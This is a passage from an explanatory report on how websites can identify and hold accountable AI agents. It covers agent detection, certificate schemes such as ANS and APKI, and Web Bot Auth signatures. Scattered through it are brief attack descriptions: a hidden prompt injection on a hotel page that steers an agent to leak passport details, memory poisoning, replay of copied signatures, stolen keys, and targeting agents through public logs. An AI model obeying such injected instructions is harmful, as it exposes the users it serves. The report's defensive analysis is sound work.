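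Signatures for AI agents, such as those in the draft standard Web Bot Auth, could follow the same course as email authentication. A signature may help identify careful operators while only they use one, but it would help little once everyone does. It would still be useful for keeping records. In email, Google can hold complaints against a domain because authentication makes it hard for anyone else to send mail in that domain's name. Spamhaus also treats authentication as one of several signals that affect a sender's reputation.

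### Why agents are harder to filter than messages

A mail server can hold a message for a minute, and the recipient will rarely notice. But an agent's actions, such as submitting an order or deleting a file, often take effect at once. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a detector that reads every request an agent makes to other programs, along with the replies. It classifies a session only after it ends, which is useful for an investigation but too late to stop a payment.

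A filter that checks agents' actions also has less text to examine than an email filter does. A phishing email has to ask for something, and its wording may reveal the fraud. An order for four concert tickets looks the same whether the buyer plans to use them or resell them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, demonstrates the problem with a "behavioural twin". The twin is an ordinary program that runs the same script as an agent and connects to the internet in the same pattern, but contacts a different remote service. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both programs or miss both. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that what matters is whether somebody has authorised the tool, which a detector cannot determine from behaviour.

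Rarity makes matters worse. Suppose that one agent session in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A site that receives a million sessions will have:

- 100 harmful sessions, of which the detector flags 99
- 999,900 harmless sessions, of which it flags 9,999

The detector would raise 10,098 alarms about agents, of which 99, or about one in 100, would be correct. If 10.71% of emails are malicious, as in TechnologyChecker's figures, about 92 in 100 of the same detector's email alarms would be correct. For even half the alarms about agents to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 10,000.

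### Telling agents from people by behaviour

Several studies from 2026 tried to recognise agents by how they type, scroll and click. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) first trained four types of detector to label each visitor as human or bot. Three of the four misclassified 30% to 39% of agents as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label, the detectors recognised every agent, even when the agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements.

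The detectors had picked up a trace of Playwright, a tool many agents use to control a browser. Playwright does not produce the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse does. An agent that controlled the browser another way might not leave this trace. The test was also easier than telling agents from humans in real traffic, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), while the agents, all running on Claude, performed other tasks such as filling in forms.

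*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven commercial and open-source agents with 56 students on the same tasks, which were booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum on a test website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and several agents pasted or inserted text instead of typing it. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut. A classifier that used only behaviour scored 0.9994 out of 1 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. On a task it had not been trained on, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding technical details about the browser, such as its fonts and screen size, raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97.

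For comparison, the researchers switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. These fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) also found that some agents got past every common defence tested. Technical traces still distinguished all the agents from people, and settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot.

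These results are encouraging for identification, but the tests were too small to establish a low rate of false alarms. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of their data for testing, which comes to about 109 human sessions. A detector that made no mistakes on those sessions could still have an actual false-alarm rate of almost 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need roughly 30,000 human sessions without a mistake. The behavioural classifier was also too slow for most of the agents, which finished their tasks within the three minutes or so of activity it needed to reach its best performance.

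More importantly, these detectors identify agents whether or not they are harmful. A site that wants no agents could use them directly, but they would give a shop that welcomes agents little help in deciding which ones to refuse. Detectors of harmful sessions can also seem more accurate than they are. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examined a detector meant to notice when an attacker had planted false information in an agent's memory. The detector's original false-alarm rate was measured on sessions that contained a failed attack. In a new test of 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, it flagged agents for looking something up in memory before sending an email, which a good assistant should do.

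### What sites could copy from email

Quarantine would suit actions that can wait. A site could hold a large transfer, a change of bank details or a new software release for an hour, and ask the user to confirm it through a channel that the agent does not control. This second check would help greatly with rare harms. If it were as accurate as the detector in the example above, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, it would reduce the 10,098 alarms to about 198, of which 98 would be correct. Quarantine would interrupt roughly one session in 100. It would work badly for tickets that sell out in minutes, because an honest buyer could lose the seats during the delay.

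A site could introduce such checks gradually, as DMARC's policies do for email. It could at first only report suspicious sessions to the agent's operator, then hold them, and finally refuse them. Experience with DMARC's "none" policy suggests that whoever sets the rules should fix a date for each step, or many participants will stay at the first.

The "report spam" button may be harder to adapt for AI agents. People can report spam with one click as soon as they see it, but a shop may not learn of a fraudulent order until weeks later, when the cardholder disputes the payment. Some sites would also have reasons to report harmless agents, such as one that compares their prices with a competitor's. Gmail can average reports from a huge number of users, but one unfair report could badly damage the reputation of an agent that visits only a few sites.

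Sender scores look more promising. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* show senders their own spam rate and whether they meet each requirement, so an honest company can fix a problem before it loses access to its readers. Agent operators could get a similar dashboard, with one score covering all of an operator's agents so that the operator could not spread complaints over thousands of names. But email's thresholds would be far too lenient. If one session in 10,000 is harmful on average, an operator could have 29 times that rate and still be under email's 0.3% limit. A limit of 0.03% would be more suitable, but a small operator with 1,000 sessions a day would exceed it with a single complaint, so small operators would need scores that cover weeks or months.

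Email providers also tell senders why they refused a message. Google returns a different code for a missing signature than for a faulty DNS record, and the code shows whether the refusal is temporary or permanent. Cloudflare, by contrast, plans to vary its responses to suspected bots at random. A site could give reasons to operators that sign their requests and unpredictable responses to everyone else.

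## Certificate authorities and certificates for agents

Email authentication shows a mail server which domain a message came from, while web certificates show a visitor's browser that it has reached the domain in its address bar. A certificate is a small file, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority (CA), that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner, reports in his blog Unmitigated Risk that in 2014 about 30% of web traffic used HTTPS, the encrypted connection that certificates make possible. By late 2024 the share was above 80%.

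Several groups now want to issue certificates to AI agents. The web's record suggests they can expect the same kinds of problems that certificate authorities (CAs) have had there. Intruders have broken into CAs, CAs have broken their own rules, and CAs have issued certificates to a great many criminals even when they followed the rules.

### How a site gets and uses a certificate

Suppose that a shop wants a certificate for shop.example.

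1. The shop's server creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to a CA.
2. The CA replies with a random token and asks the shop to publish it on its website or in its DNS records. Only someone who controls the domain should be able to do this.
3. The CA finds the token, submits the planned certificate to public logs, and receives signed timestamps in return.
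4. The CA signs the certificate, which contains the domain name, the public key, an expiry date and the timestamps.
5. When a customer visits, the server presents the certificate and signs some fresh data to prove that it holds the private key.
6. The browser checks the name, the date and the timestamps, and makes sure that the signature leads back to a CA on its list of trusted CAs.

The second step used to be much weaker. CAs would email an address such as webmaster@shop.example, or send a fax to the number in the domain's public registration, and issue the certificate if anyone answered. Hurst points out that the mailbox might by then belong to an outside contractor or to nobody in particular. CAs also now repeat the check more often. The industry is cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47, which means about eight renewals a year.

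Short certificate lifetimes partly make up for weak revocation. If a thief steals the shop's private key, the shop can ask the CA to revoke the certificate, and the CA then publishes the revocation. But browsers have often connected anyway when they could not check with the CA, because refusing would break websites whenever the CA's server was down. An attacker who controls the customer's connection can exploit this by blocking the CA's answer. Expiry is more dependable because the browser reads the date from the certificate itself.

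### How browser makers remove a CA

A browser accepts a certificate for almost any domain from any CA on its list, so one weak CA endangers almost every site. In 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for google.com. Somebody used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 affected IP addresses.

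DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not warn the browser makers. The false Google certificate worked for about seven weeks, until an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of Google's genuine keys. Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt in September.

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs, after this attack. A company can now watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018, so an attacker who keeps a certificate out of the logs cannot use it against Chrome users.

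Each log is a Merkle tree, a structure that makes it hard to rewrite old entries unnoticed. The log computes a short fingerprint of every certificate, combines them in pairs to make new fingerprints, and repeats this until a single fingerprint remains at the top. A change to any entry would change the top fingerprint, which outsiders have already recorded. To prove that a certificate is among *n* entries, the log supplies only about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or 30 for a billion entries.

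Browser makers have also removed CAs that nobody had hacked. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing a pattern of rule violations and unkept promises to improve. Chrome continued to trust certificates that Entrust had logged before a cut-off date in November until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers time to switch. The cut-off depended on the logs' timestamps, so Entrust could not get around it by backdating certificates.

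The removals worked because a few companies control the lists of trusted CAs, and a CA cannot sell web certificates unless it is on them. This gives browser makers unusually strong power to correct CAs, but they use it only when a CA certifies the wrong party or breaks the rules for issuing certificates. They do not remove a CA for having customers who run scams.

### Valid certificates on dishonest sites

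Most phishing sites have valid certificates. PhishLabs, whose figures appeared in the Anti-Phishing Working Group's reports, found HTTPS on 83% of phishing sites in early 2021. The CAs had usually issued these certificates correctly. A lookalike domain passes their check because the fraudster controls it, which is also why it passes DMARC.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates automatically, argued in 2015 that CAs should not police content. A CA sees little of what a site publishes, especially after issuing the certificate, while services such as Google Safe Browsing scan the web continuously. Let's Encrypt was also reluctant to become a censor. The argument about visibility applies at least as strongly to agents, because the sites an agent visits can see what it does there and the CA cannot.

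For a higher price, a CA will also check which company is behind a domain. Browsers used to display the company's name beside the address for certificates with the most thorough check, known as Extended Validation (EV). In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson and colleagues (2019) found no significant change in Chrome users' behaviour when the name disappeared. That result is better evidence about people's attention than about the check itself, because an agent or a site could read the name every time. But a legal name can mislead software too. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky, separate from the payments company Stripe, and obtained an EV certificate for it.

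### The Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) begins with two ways ordinary certificates could fail agents. In one, a company's payment agent is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but an impostor has set up a lookalike domain with a valid certificate. In the other, the genuine supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes the model behind its agent, while the certificate stays the same.

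ANS gives each agent a name that contains a domain and a version number, such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. Registration has four main steps:

1. The operator applies to a registration authority, which tests control of the domain with a token, as web CAs do.
2. The operator obtains two certificates. A public CA issues a normal one for the domain, and a private CA issues an identity certificate for the domain and version together.
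3. The registration authority enters the registration in a public log modelled on Certificate Transparency.
4. The operator adds DNS records that point to the log entry.

The private CA is necessary because the rules for public web certificates forbid names in the ANS format. Public CAs are also moving away from identifying visitors. Hurst explains that Chrome set 15 June 2026 as the date from which it would reject newly issued web certificates that also identify the client, the party that opens a connection. An agent that visits a site is a client, so it needs a certificate from another source. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* describes this split in the company's own service, where GoDaddy's public CA can issue the domain certificate and a private ANS authority issues the other certificate.

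An agent that meets another agent can then choose how much to check. Courtney and colleagues define three tiers. Bronze is a check of the normal certificate, Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint in the DNS, and Gold adds a check of the log. The tiers describe only how thorough the check was and do not grade the agent, so two companies that deal with the same agent may reach different tiers.

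ANS is further along than most proposals of its kind but still unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone post a draft. The document by Courtney and colleagues is an individual draft without the backing of an IETF working group, and it was due to expire on 15 October 2026. On 10 November the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS as a project with seven specification documents and the support of 11 organisations. The foundation called the specification "formalized" in its announcement, but the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the documents as drafts under active development. GoDaddy has run an early version since October 2025.

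Some details have changed since the April draft. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that the identity certificate is now optional. If so, an operator can join without the certificate that ties an agent to a particular version.

### A different model behind the same name

ANS only partly solves the two problems that motivated it. The impostor with the lookalike domain could register its own agent, pass the token test and receive genuine ANS certificates. Proof of the company's legal identity would help, but the April draft makes it optional. The payment agent is safe if it already knows the supplier's correct domain, but then an ordinary certificate would also have exposed the impostor.

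An unreported model change is harder to detect. ANS requires a new version number whenever the operator changes an agent's software or capabilities, but it relies on the operator to report the change. A monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, so it won't detect a model change that leaves the records and description unchanged.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) said that ANS would let people verify whether an agent's code remains "authentic and unchanged". Courtney and colleagues are more careful, saying that ANS proves which version somebody declared and when, and leaving proof of what is actually running to future work.

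Even proof of an agent's code would leave much of its behaviour undetermined. The operator of a travel assistant registered as version 1.0.0 might rewrite its standing instructions so that it favours hotels that pay commission, or connect it to a tool that can make payments. Under the ANS rules, either change should lead to a new version. The company that supplies the model might also update it, perhaps without telling the operator. A hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction to forward the traveller's passport details. This prompt injection would change the agent's behaviour for a single session, and the operator would have nothing new to register.

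A new version also does not necessarily replace the old one. *Why the Agent Economy Needs a Digital Passport*, Courtney's earlier account of GoDaddy's system, describes how the old version's certificate is automatically revoked after a grace period of 24 to 72 hours. The April draft sets no deadline, so an operator can keep a faulty version valid for as long as it renews the certificate.

### Scores next to the certificate

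Courtney and colleagues leave it to outside audits and separate scoring services to determine whether an agent is safe to deal with. The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026) calls for such a service to produce five scores from 0 to 100 and forbids combining any of them. It illustrates the scores with two imaginary agents.

| Score | Examples of the evidence | Travel agent | Trading bot |
|---|---|---|---|
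| Integrity | Time since registration, frequency of code changes | 72 | 65 |
| Identity | Type of certificate, link to a legal entity | 90 | 55 |
| Solvency | Proof of funds, insurance | 15 | 85 |
| Behaviour | Disputes, ratings, endorsements | 78 | 60 |
| Safety | Adversarial tests, audits, origin of the model | 88 | 45 |

The travel agent has a higher average than the trading bot, at 69 against 62, but the specification recommends it only for reading information, while the trading bot qualifies for small purchases. The main difference is that the trading bot could pay for damage it caused. It is sensible for a business partner to ask about this, but it means that an agent recommended for trade is not necessarily especially safe.

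The five headings are fixed, but each scoring service chooses its own formula, much as credit bureaus do. Behaviour is the least developed of the five. The specification requires services to give observations less weight as they age, with complaints losing weight more slowly than praise, but it does not define who observes the agents.

It also has trouble with identities that change. Behavioural reputation belongs to the domain and carries over between versions, so an agent with an entirely new model would inherit the old one's record. But when a registration has been revoked, a scoring service must not pass its reputation on to a new registration at the same domain. This rule prevents someone who buys a domain from inheriting the seller's good reputation. Read literally, it would also let an operator with a bad record revoke its own registration and start again, which is known as whitewashing.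 A scoring service could prevent this by tracking the company behind the domain, if the company has chosen to identify itself.

Under the specification, services should treat a very low score as a reason to hide an agent from search results, but the score does not cause the agent to lose its certificate. Revocation is left to the registration authority. In the April draft, the authority revokes a certificate when the agent shuts down, its domain expires or someone else takes control of the domain. The draft does not list misconduct as a reason for revocation.

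### Scores inside the certificate

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes putting the score in the certificate. The certificate would also list the agent's permissions, model and chain of authority. Sharif cites a survey by the identity company HID Global in which 16% of enterprises said they already issue certificates to AI agents, and argues that those certificates lack most of what a site needs to know. APKI is at an earlier stage than ANS. Sharif is its only author, no IETF group has adopted it, and it was due to expire on 10 October 2026.

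The score runs from 0 to 100. Below 20 an agent gets no access, and from 80 it can handle financial work. The CA calculates the starting score from five components:

- up to 30 points for the strength of the evidence about the agent
- up to 20 for the organisation's reputation
- up to 15 for information about the model
- up to 15 for evidence about the code
- up to 20 for the agent's history

An agent with no history can therefore start with a score of 80, in the top tier. Each successful operation then adds up to 2 points, a policy violation subtracts 10 to 25, and a security incident resets the score to zero.

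The score also falls when the agent is idle:

current score = max(0, last score − points lost per hour × hours elapsed)

Sharif calls a decay of 2 points an hour typical. At that rate, an office agent that stops work at 6 p.m. on Friday with a score of 80 would drop below 20 early on Sunday, and he recommends that the CA revoke the certificate at that level. By Monday morning the score would be zero, although the agent had done nothing wrong. The decay limits the damage from stolen credentials, but it also makes the score partly a measure of how busy an agent is.

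A bigger weakness of APKI is that each organisation runs its own CA, whose scoring system rates the organisation's own agents. A site can subtract points from organisations it distrusts, and Sharif wants different people to run the scoring and the CA, but the organisation still has an interest in rating its agents generously. The score also depends on reports from sites, and dishonest parties can submit false ones.

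The permissions are more promising than the score. A certificate might allow an agent to spend at most £50 per order. A site could then refuse a £60 order whatever the reason for it, without having to predict how the agent will behave. But separate sites can't easily enforce limits over a period. An agent limited to £50 a day could spend £50 at each of 20 shops, £1,000 in total, unless a payment company tracked its spending across all of them.

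Certificates can mark an added field as critical, which means software must reject the certificate if it cannot process that field. Sharif recommends marking the permissions field as non-critical so that existing software will still accept the certificates. He also requires sites to refuse access if they cannot read the permissions. New software can follow that rule, but older software will ignore the field and accept the agent without any spending limit.

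### Claims that a certifier can check

An agent certificate is useful only if someone can check its contents. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could cover an agent's tools, its capabilities, how independently it may act and how it handles sensitive data. Some of these claims can be verified much more reliably than others.

| Claim | Who could check it | What could make it untrue |
|---|---|---|
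| The holder of the key controls this domain | A CA, with a token | Theft of the key or sale of the domain |
| A particular company runs the agent | A CA, from company records | Sale of the business |
| The agent may spend £50 per order | Whoever grants the permission | A change to the permission |
| The agent runs a particular model | An auditor, or special hardware | A model update |
| A person reviews the agent's actions | An auditor, at the time of the audit | A reviewer who stops paying attention |
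| The agent will never harm a customer | Nobody at present | A new instruction, tool or web page |

Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can give guarantees like the last claim, and they warn that certifying them could create a false sense of security. Testing provides only limited assurance. If an auditor runs an agent through 10,000 tasks and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, so an operator with a million sessions a day could have about 300 failures. The auditor would also have to assume that real sessions resemble the test, but attackers will look for situations that the test left out.

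Claims about the model are easier to support. Sharif acknowledges that an operator can easily lie about which model it uses, and recommends stronger evidence for regulated industries. Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running. Hurst describes how Apple uses this in Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on remote servers. Apple publishes every version of the server software for inspection, and a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. Hurst would like CAs to adopt a similar design. CAs would still need auditors, but anyone relying on a certificate could check which software had issued it, instead of depending only on audits that sample evidence supplied by the CA.

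Such proof would expose the supplier that quietly changed its model, if the hardware measures the model. It would not show how the model responds to a malicious web page. Sharif leaves prompt injection itself out of APKI's scope and relies on short-lived certificates and falling scores to contain hijacked agents. A hijacked agent still holds its key, so it passes every identity check until its certificate expires or the CA revokes it.

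Certifiers can also fail for commercial reasons. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that TRUSTe often failed to make the checks it claimed to. They also cite Edelman (2009), who found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This is probably due to adverse selection, since companies that customers would otherwise distrust benefit most from a seal, and lax checks let them buy one. Chan and colleagues recommend overseeing those who certify agents and requiring them to disclose how they work.

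### Who would remove a bad agent CA

No organisation yet vets CAs for agent certificates the way browser makers do for websites. A site that wants to accept ANS identity certificates has to decide for itself whether to trust the private CA and install that CA's key. Courtney and colleagues hope for a market of many registration authorities under a standards body, but leave the rules for disputes and for supervising CAs to a later document. Under APKI, organisations agree in advance whose CAs they accept. That could work between a manufacturer and its suppliers, but a shop cannot make an agreement with the operator of every agent that might visit.

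Cloudflare could plausibly fill the gap. Its technology chief, Dane Knecht, said in the Linux Foundation's June announcement that the company was "fully committed" to supporting ANS. If Cloudflare checked agent certificates for the sites behind its network, an agent CA could hardly do without its approval. That would give one company the kind of power over CAs that several browser makers share today. Cloudflare also sells bot controls to the same sites.

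Agent CAs would also need faster revocation than the web has.

| System | Usual lifetime of a certificate | Time for a revocation to reach others |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | Months, falling to 47 days at most | Hours or days, and some browsers may miss it |
| ANS | The private CA decides | Under 5 minutes in the April draft's targets |
| APKI | One hour | Between one second and one minute |

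The ANS and APKI figures are design goals, and neither document reports measurements. Le Fil IA puts the worst-case revocation delay for ANS at 2 hours and 10 minutes, which occurs when an agent relies on a stored proof instead of checking the log. An agent that takes one action a second could take 7,800 actions in that time. Still, both designs provide for revocation, which Web Bot Auth lacks.

Fast revocation helps only after someone has noticed the problem. DigiNotar knew about its intruder more than a month before the public did, but even instant revocation would not have protected Gmail users from a certificate that DigiNotar had overlooked.

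### Holding operators to what they declared

The best argument for agent certificates is that they make operators accountable. A site can record complaints under a certified name, which is far more stable than an IP address, and if the name can be traced to a company, the site's owner knows whom to sue. Chan and colleagues add that operators would have a reason to adopt good practices if sites preferred agents whose certificates confirmed those practices. For example, a bank might accept payment orders only from agents whose operators keep a person in charge of large transfers.

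A public log strengthens this because operators cannot later change what they declared. In Courtney's example of a payment dispute, if agents sign their messages with keys tied to a version, an auditor can show which registered version sent an instruction and that nobody altered it on the way. If the supplier in the earlier example swapped its model after the audit and kept declaring version 1.0.0, the log would not reveal the swap. But if a former employee revealed it, the supplier could not claim to have announced it. The signed and dated false declaration would be much better evidence than a web page the supplier could edit afterwards.

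Outsiders also have to be able to trust the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if one company runs both the registration authority and the log, an intruder there could forge entries with no independent check. They propose publishing the log's top fingerprint on a ledger the company does not control. Sharif requires the logs to be independent of the CAs and recommends at least two logs in different countries.

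This kind of accountability covers only some agents. ANS is designed for agents that have a domain and an address where others can reach them, such as an invoicing service. A shopping assistant running in a customer's browser usually has neither. If its operator registered one name for all copies, a ticket site could identify the operator but could not tell a family buying four tickets from a reseller buying forty.

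Public logs can also harm honest operators. Sharif notes that anyone could read an APKI log to learn which agents a company runs, what they are permitted to do and how high they score. An attacker could look for agents allowed to make large payments, see which model each one uses, and try prompt injections that have already worked on that model.

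## Signed requests under Web Bot Auth

An agent's certificate is only useful if sites trust whoever issued it, and few issuers have that trust yet. Web Bot Auth needs no issuer. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website, and the agent signs requests with the matching private key. Any site can fetch the public key and check the signature, so a programmer with a laptop and a cheap domain name can take part without anyone's approval.

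Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, posted the first drafts to an IETF mailing list in April 2025 (Meunier, 2025). Meunier and Major, who works at Google, wrote the current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). An IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026, which puts it a stage ahead of the ANS and APKI drafts. The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general 2024 standard for signing web requests, and adds rules about what an agent must sign and where a site can find the key.

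Meunier and Major wanted a method that works between parties with no earlier relationship. An operator could give a site a secret password, but it would have to repeat this for every site its agent might visit. It could also buy its own block of IP addresses, but these blocks are expensive and may come with a previous owner's bad reputation.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that a travel assistant whose operator owns travelbot.example looks up flights on airline.example.

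1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed location on travelbot.example.
2. Before each request, the agent assembles a short text to sign. It must contain at least the airline's domain name, the address that leads to the key directory, the times when the signature begins and expires, and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The agent signs this text with the private key and sends its request with three extra headers, which are lines of text like the User-Agent string.
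4. The airline reads the address in the Signature-Agent header and fetches the key directory, unless it has a recent copy.
5. The airline finds the key with the right fingerprint, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the expiry time.
6. If everything matches, the airline can record, limit or refuse requests from travelbot.example, as it might do with an IP address.

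Here is such a request, with the fingerprint and signature shortened:

```
GET /flights?to=JFK HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travelbot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
                 keyid="Xk3v...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:pT9qLw...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
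|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Where to find the operator's public keys |
| "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The parts of the request that the agent signed: the airline's domain name and the line above |
| created and expires | The signature is valid for 60 seconds, from 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 (computers count the seconds since 1970) |
| keyid | The fingerprint of the key |
| tag | A label that separates Web Bot Auth signatures from signatures made for other purposes |
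| Signature | The signature itself |

The airline can check signatures itself or leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, which can keep one copy of each key for all the sites behind its network. If speed matters, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site answer first, check the signature afterwards, and penalise the sender's later requests if the signature was invalid. That would be fine for a request to see a timetable, but a payment would go through before the signature was checked.

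The fourth step carries some risk because a stranger chooses the address that the airline fetches. That address could lead to an enormous file, or to a machine inside the airline's own network. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the size and duration of a fetch and banning internal addresses. If the fetch fails, the airline should treat the request as unverified, which is different from finding a false signature.

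The fifth step is open to a subtler attack. An attacker could publish a key on its own domain, let the airline save it, and then send a request that names Google's address but uses the attacker's key. If the airline searched its saved keys by fingerprint alone, it would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and credit the request to Google. Google could not detect this, because the airline would never contact Google's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and the key together.

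### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the named address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not reveal who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

All three gaps could matter to the airline. Travelbot.example might belong to a well-known company or to a fraudster who registered it yesterday. If a prompt injection has taken over the agent, its harmful requests will still have valid signatures. The airline also can't tell whether a customer asked for a booking or the agent misunderstood. Cloudflare notes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," so knowing that a visitor is automated is little help in deciding whether to admit it.

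How much the address proves depends on where the operator publishes its keys. The default location is reserved by web standards for the domain's owner. The draft also lets operators publish keys on any other page. If many customers can publish pages on the same domain, a key on one of those pages shows only that its holder controls that page.

The main benefit is that a site can recognise a returning agent. An operator can replace its keys as often as it likes by publishing the new key beside the old one and removing the old one later. The address stays the same, so the airline's records still apply.

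A signature also doesn't depend on the agent's IP address, so the airline can refuse travelbot.example without refusing everyone else who shares its IP addresses. But it would still turn away all of travelbot's honest users. Some names cover more than one company's agents. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents, signs browser traffic with the service's own key. Amazon plans to give each customer a separate key, but until it does, a site cannot use the signature to tell one customer's agent from another's.

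A request can carry several signatures. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent opens a page through another company's remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The browser's signature covers the agent's, so the site can tell that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed. The signatures don't show whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or what Alice wanted. The draft leaves delegation to other specifications.

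### Copied signatures

The signature in the example covers the airline's name but not the page or the action. Anyone who copies it before it expires, 60 seconds after signing, can attach it to a different request to the same airline, such as one that submits a booking form instead of reading a timetable. The copy would fail at a hotel's website because the signed text names the airline.

People disagree about how much this matters. When Meunier presented the first drafts, Dennis Jackson replied on the mailing list that an encrypted connection hides the signature from everyone except parties the site trusts, so impersonation might not be a concern. Meunier agreed that encryption reduces the risk, but noted that the draft did not require it. The current draft recommends encryption but still does not require it. The site and any company that filters its traffic can read even an encrypted request,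 so a copy could leak from their logs.

Operators can limit the damage from a copied signature by making signatures expire quickly. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, and the signature in their sample request lasts about three hours. According to Rijo, Cloudflare advises about one minute. At one request per second, someone could send 86,400 requests with a copied signature that lasts 24 hours, compared with 60 if it lasts one minute.

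Agents can also sign more of the request, including the page address and whether the request reads or submits something. These additions don't cover the body, which in an order might contain the amount and the delivery address. To protect the body, the agent has to add a fingerprint of it and sign that too. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch a page, and because agents would have to hold back large uploads while they computed the fingerprint. Leaving it optional is a sensible default for crawlers, but a shop that takes orders from agents should require it.

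A site can block copies more directly by asking for a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once. The site must then remember each nonce until the signature expires, and all its servers must share that record, or a thief could use the copy at a second server. Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces, so it advises such short signature lifetimes.

### Removing a stolen key

A stolen private key is worse than a copied signature because the thief can sign any request to any site. The draft provides no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for sites to fetch the updated version. Sites save a copy of the directory for as long as the operator allows, which is one day (86,400 seconds) in the draft's example.

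If the airline fetches the directory at 9:00 on Monday, and the operator discovers a theft and removes the key at 9:10, the airline may go on accepting the thief's requests until 9:00 on Tuesday. Other sites will have fetched the directory at other times, so the thief would lose access to them one by one over the day, after 12 hours on average if the fetches were evenly spread. The operator has no way to warn the sites sooner. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster defence, but these do little against a thief who can make new signatures with the stolen key.

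An operator could tell sites to keep their copies for only five minutes. Each busy site would then fetch the directory up to 288 times a day instead of once, and depend more on the operator's server. The draft forbids sites to discard a saved key just because a fetch failed, so that an outage is less likely to invalidate an operator's keys everywhere.

However, this rule could help a thief. If an operator reacts to a theft by taking its whole server offline, or an attacker knocks the server offline, the stolen key might remain usable for longer. Browsers face much the same choice when they can't reach a certificate authority to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The safer response to a theft is to keep the directory online and publish a version without the stolen key. Operators can also give each key an expiry date, which the draft's sample directory sets at 30 days after the start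 date.

### Operators that change their name

If the airline refuses travelbot.example, the same agent can return the next day as travelbot2.example. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and do not try to prevent it, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. An honest operator would lose its good record by changing its name, but an abuser can escape a bad record by buying a new domain.

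Changing identifiers can be even easier. When an operator publishes keys on ordinary web pages, each page address counts as a separate identifier, so one domain can supply as many as the operator wants. The draft requires sites to ignore anything after a question mark in the address, so varying that part doesn't create new identifiers, but the operator can still create new pages. A site that has trouble with one address may therefore need to block the whole domain.

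The protocol also gives sites no way to share their opinions of an agent. If the airline catches travelbot.example making fraudulent bookings, a hotel will not learn of it. Meunier and Major leave this out on purpose, along with any rules for how an agent earns trust. A separate blocklist could fill this gap, but it should list the addresses where agents publish their keys rather than the keys themselves, because operators are supposed to replace keys regularly.

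### Requests without a signature

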